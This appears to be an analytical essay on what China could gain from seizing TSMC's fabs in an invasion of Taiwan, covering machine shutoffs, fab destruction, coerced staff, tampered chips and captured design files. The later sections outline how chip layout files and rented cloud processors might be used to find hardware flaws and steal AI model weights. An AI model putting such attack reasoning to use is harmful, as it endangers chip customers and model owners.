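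The evidence for a remote off switch is weaker. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (May 2024) cited unnamed people saying that both companies had ways to disable the machines. The full report, republished by TechCentral, adds that ASML reassured the Dutch government it could shut down its EUV machines remotely. The Dutch government had also run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

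Several people seem to have described the same ability to shut off ASML's machines, and it is technically plausible because ASML already services and updates them. But nobody has explained publicly how the shutoff works. If it needs a signal from the Netherlands, ASML would have to send it before the fighting cut Taiwan's internet cables or Chinese soldiers unplugged the machines. The timing would matter less if the machines stopped whenever they went too long without ASML's approval.

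TSMC's own staff could also disable machines by hand. The unnamed sources said that even without sabotage, EUV machines soon stop working if ASML doesn't supply parts.

The reported shutoff covers only EUV machines. TSMC has many older lines that don't use them, and Chinese companies already run similar processes. An occupier would have a better chance of restarting these older lines than of making Nvidia's processors.

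### The proposal to destroy the fabs

In *Broken Nest*, published in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought for it, so they wanted to deter an invasion by making Taiwan worthless to China, without threatening a war between nuclear powers.

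Beijing would have to believe the threat, so McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants once someone had confirmed an invasion. They also suggested that Taiwan publicise plans to fire missiles at chip factories in China, including SMIC's in Shanghai. They cited Sweden as a precedent, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded.

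Once an invasion had begun, the threat to destroy the fabs would have failed to prevent it, and Taiwan's leaders would have little to gain from destroying their country's most valuable industry. An automatic mechanism would avoid that problem but create a worse one, because a false alarm could wreck the fabs in peacetime.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objected that destroying TSMC would help China win the war, because Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their missiles, and preferred a chip embargo. The US Army War College reports that another critic, Eric Chan, disagreed with the article on many points. McKinney and Harris also admitted that Beijing might invade whatever the consequences. If China's leaders want Taiwan for nationalist reasons, the loss of its fabs may not stop them.

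No government has publicly adopted the idea of destroying the fabs, though some American politicians have talked about it. In 2023 Robert O'Brien, President Trump's former national security adviser, said that the United States and its allies would never let the fabs fall into Chinese hands. That May Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, mentioned the possibility of warning Beijing that the United States would blow up TSMC. He later said he had only been describing a proposal under debate. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, answered that the armed forces wouldn't tolerate anyone destroying Taiwan's facilities.

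### Getting the engineers out

McKinney and Harris also wanted the United States and its allies to offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and prepare to evacuate them quickly. In October 2022 Bloomberg reported that American officials had considered this in their worst-case planning. Neither government has published a plan, so it is unclear whether a detailed one exists.

An evacuation would be difficult to time. If the United States wanted to fly out 3,000 engineers, each with three relatives, it would have to move 12,000 people, or 40 flights of 300 passengers. A few airports could manage this in a day or two in peacetime, but China would probably attack the airports first. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told McKinney and Harris that China's forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours.

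The flights would therefore have to leave before the war started. That could cause panic in Taiwan and persuade Beijing that the United States had given up on the island. Some engineers might also refuse to go.

TSMC has already moved some of its expertise abroad by sending experienced staff to Arizona and Japan. An occupier couldn't reach them, though it could threaten their families in Taiwan.

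### What an occupier could take by force

Even if the fabs survived and most of the engineers stayed, Chinese forces could seize only what was in the buildings, and production uses up parts and chemicals every day.

| What the fabs need | Where it is | What force could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly in Taiwan | Attendance, though not necessarily good work |
| Machine service | Toolmakers' local staff, with experts and software abroad | Routine maintenance |
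| Spare parts | Stock in Taiwan, factories mainly in the United States, Europe and Japan | The stock |
| Chemicals | Stock in Taiwan, with many specialist makers in Japan | The stock |
| Design software | Installed copies, mostly under licence from American firms | Copies that keep working without the supplier |
| Customers' files | TSMC's computers | Everything that TSMC hasn't erased or encrypted |

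Earlier conquerors could profit from oil fields and farmland as soon as they held the territory. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that holding a foundry is not enough to profit from it, because no country can supply everything a foundry needs. They think China would have more reason to invade if TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese supplies alone.

This argument depends on foreign governments continuing to refuse supplies. The world would have lost most of its supply of advanced chips, and Apple, Nvidia and others might press their governments to let the fabs restart under Chinese control. The Netherlands and Japan would also lose sales under an embargo. I expect the United States would resist at first, but nobody can be sure how long the embargo would last.

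China might be able to replace some suppliers, but probably not ASML. The US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML denied. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) examines what China could learn from a single machine. It concludes that engineers could learn about the machine's components and some of its design, but couldn't get from it the experience needed to keep thousands of processes working together, or ASML's relationships with its suppliers.

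The pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026) is more worried. *Lithography War* opposes an American bill that would stop ASML from servicing its machines in China. About 350 of its advanced machines there use an older technology than EUV. The engineer argues that if ASML stopped servicing them, a Chinese toolmaker could take over, copy the parts and collect operating data that even the fabs can't see today.

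Both arguments may be right, because they concern different periods. In the first year, an occupier would struggle to keep TSMC's EUV machines working. Over ten years, Chinese engineers with dozens of machines to dismantle might learn enough to build better ones of their own. That would help China's chip industry, but it wouldn't help Beijing tamper with foreign customers' chips soon after an invasion.

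China could bring some of its own staff. China Brief found dozens of former TSMC specialists at Huawei, working in areas such as lithography and etching, and others at CXMT and YMTC. Many appear to have come from TSMC's plants in China, so they would be more useful on its older production lines than on its 3-nanometre ones.

### Coerced staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

The best recent example of an army taking over a complex industrial site is Russia's seizure of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022. The plant has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. Ukrainian operators stayed in the control rooms, and the plant continued to supply Ukraine's grid for about six months. The operators shut down the last working reactor that September, after fighting had repeatedly damaged the power lines.

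Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, then tried to make the staff sign new contracts. According to Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights organisation, Rosatom employees and Russian security officers questioned large numbers of workers to intimidate them. Rosatom staff were sometimes present when workers were interrogated or tortured. Kohanets reports in *Hundreds Detained, Tortured, and Coerced in Russian-Occupied Enerhodar, Including Nuclear Plant Staff* that the organisation documented at least 226 illegal detentions in the plant's town, though not all the victims worked at the plant. According to *They beat us all night*, one operator told the organisation's researchers that his captors beat him all night and then told him his shift began in two hours.

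Ukraine's nuclear company said 2,500 workers still refused, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Human rights activists count 7 torture chambers*. The plant later told the UN's nuclear watchdog, the IAEA, that it had about 5,000 staff, far fewer than before the war, and 800 vacancies. In April 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Kyiv Independent that the plant had enough staff "considering it is in cold shutdown", a state in which the reactors produce no power but their fuel still needs cooling.

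Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) reported that the plant was still generating no electricity in November 2026. Staffing is one reason, and safety is another. Ukrainska Pravda's *IAEA reports "serious safety risks" at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) reported that Grossi said in September 2025 that none of the reactors could restart safely under the conditions at the time, when only one outside power line still worked and the cooling pond was running low. Arms Control Today's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* counts 25 complete losses of outside power since the war began, 13 of them within four months.

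So an occupier can use violence to keep enough skilled people at work to look after a dangerous site. The plant also kept producing for the first six months with soldiers on the premises. After that, war damage prevented production, so nobody can tell whether the coerced staff could have restarted the reactors and run them well.

Fabs would be harder to run this way, for three reasons:

- Russia operates reactors of the same Soviet-designed type, so Rosatom could send people who understood the plant. No Chinese company runs a production line with EUV machines.
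- Nuclear operators have a strong reason to keep working, because an accident could harm their families and neighbours. TSMC's engineers could let production fail without endangering anyone nearby.
- It is easy to see whether a power station is producing electricity. Mistakes in a fab may not show until tests weeks later, and managers can't easily tell sabotage from bad luck.

Small lapses add up quickly in chipmaking. Suppose a chip needs 1,000 steps and each one succeeds 99.95% of the time, independently of the others. About 61% of the chips will work (0.9995^1000). If careless work lowers the success rate of each step to 99.9%, only 37% will. An engineer could lower the yield that much without doing anything a guard would notice.

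An occupied Taiwan might in one respect be easier to manage than Zaporizhzhia, which is close to the front line. If the war ended quickly, China could repair the power supply and offer engineers high salaries as well as threatening them. Some would probably cooperate, especially if they saw no prospect of liberation.

### Chinese proposals for ruling Taiwan

Beijing could treat a conquered Taiwan as Chinese territory and apply its own laws there, including the mobilisation law. Its plans for governing the island are mostly secret, but Chinese scholars have published some ideas.

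*After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor, 2026) describes an August 2024 paper from a research institute in Xiamen, in which scholars urged Beijing to set up a shadow government for Taiwan on the mainland at once, so that it would be ready to take over. The scholars admitted that opposition to unification had deepened, that Hong Kong's system wouldn't suit Taiwan, and that many Chinese officials knew little about the island. The paper wasn't official policy, and it soon disappeared from China's internet.

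Fewer proposals deal with chips. The best known came in a 2022 speech by Chen Wenling, chief economist at a government-run think tank in Beijing. Chen argued that China should seize TSMC if the West sanctioned China as it had sanctioned Russia. But the speech doesn't show how officials would run the company.

A political purge could make the staffing problem worse. Blanchette and McGregor estimate that 6.5 million people, about a third of Taiwan's voters, support the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist. They expect professionals and business leaders to have to show loyalty to the Communist Party or risk losing their jobs. If TSMC's engineers have similar politics to other voters, strict loyalty tests could remove many of the people the fabs need. Beijing might exempt engineers, but it would then be relying on people it distrusts.

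### Chips in production on the day of the takeover

Even if the fabs worked, Beijing would need someone to accept the altered chips. Nvidia and other foreign customers would probably stop buying from an occupied fab, because of sanctions or because they no longer trusted the chips. Chinese customers might still buy them, but Beijing would have little reason to sabotage its own companies. To reach foreign customers, it would have to pass the altered chips off as ones made elsewhere or before the takeover.

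The most obvious candidates are chips that TSMC had started but not delivered. Their number equals the number started each month multiplied by the months each one takes. An advanced processor needs roughly 80 masks, and a fab typically takes a day or more per mask layer, so a wafer spends about three months in the fab. Packaging and testing might add a month and a half.

If TSMC started enough wafers each month for one million working AI processors, about 4.5 million would be in production on any given day. The table divides them by stage, assuming the fab takes one month to make the transistors and two to add the wiring.

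| Stage | Time | Processors in process | What an occupier could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making transistors | 1 month | 1 million | Circuits, in layers not yet printed |
| Adding wiring | 2 months | 2 million | Connections, in layers not yet printed |
| Packaging and testing | 1.5 months | 1.5 million | Other parts in the package, but not the processor's circuits |

The one million a month and the length of each stage are illustrations. If TSMC made twice as many processors, the totals would double.

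An occupier could alter only a small fraction of the partly finished wafers. A sudden power failure would ruin many of them. To alter the rest, engineers would need to plan a change, make new masks and restart the line, which could take months. They could save time if Chinese spies had stolen the design beforehand and specialists had already prepared the change. Even then, the layers they needed to change might already have been printed.

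The customers would also know which chips were unfinished, because TSMC tells them how their orders are progressing. They could refuse every processor that hadn't left Taiwan before the invasion. The world's AI companies would lose most of the 4.5 million, but few would reach them with a trojan inside. The losses would include dies made in Arizona and Korean HBM that had reached Taiwan for packaging.

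### Chips in transit, old stock and brokers

Finished processors would be easier to exploit. Some would be in warehouses, at airports or in the Taiwanese factories that build them into servers. Commercial flights would probably stop before Chinese troops landed, leaving these goods stuck on the island. As at a blockade inspection point, Chinese officers could tamper with the circuit boards or the software stored on them, but not with the processors' circuits.

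Nvidia could recognise its own processors by their serial numbers and the secret keys inside them, which would help it find fakes. But a genuine processor on an altered board might still pass these checks. The safest policy would be to reject anything that was in Taiwan when the invasion began.

Prices would rise sharply, and a less careful buyer, such as a small cloud company, might buy from a broker without asking where the chips had come from. Huawei used Sophgo to hide who was ordering chips from TSMC, and Beijing could use similar companies to hide who was selling them.

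Processors made before the invasion and stored abroad would be safe from tampering by the occupier. They would also be very valuable, so dishonest sellers would have a reason to put earlier dates on newer chips and sell them as old stock. Counterfeiters already do this with scarce parts.

This trick would work better with cheap chips than with AI processors. TSMC makes thousands of products, many of them simple controllers that pass through several distributors before reaching a server. An occupier might also be able to keep making these chips, because they come from older production lines. But Beijing couldn't easily choose who bought them, so the trick would be poor for spying on a particular company, though it could still cause failures in many places.

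### What captured design files would be worth

TSMC's computers hold the layout of every chip it makes, including most of the AI processors already in the world's data centres. An occupier with those files could look for weaknesses in chips that customers had bought years earlier and still trusted, even if the fabs had stopped working, the engineers refused to help and nobody would buy new chips from it.

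An attacker with the layout files could use software to work out how a chip's transistors connect, instead of having to strip the chip one layer at a time and photograph billions of tiny features under a microscope. The files wouldn't show what each circuit was for, so specialists would still need months or years to analyze the design. They might then find a flaw in a security check, or a test feature that gave access to data inside the chip.

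Nvidia can keep the secret keys that approve its firmware away from TSMC, so Chinese engineers couldn't use the layout files alone to make altered firmware that a processor would accept. They would also need access to the target. In a cloud data centre, they might get it simply by renting a processor under a false name and running their own program on it. If a flaw let them read another customer's data, they could steal part of a model's weights.

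Nvidia could fix some flaws with new firmware, but not every flaw in the circuits, and it might not know which one the attackers had found. Since AI processors may stay in use for several years, the files would keep much of their value long after the fabs had stopped.

No state is publicly known to have used a foundry's captured files this way. Chinese spies could try to steal the files without an invasion, but an invasion would let China take far more at once, along with the engineers who could explain them.

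TSMC could prepare by encrypting the design files, so that it could make them unreadable in seconds by erasing the keys. But the masks in the fabs also contain the designs, and staff would have to destroy many thousands of them by hand before Chinese soldiers reached them.
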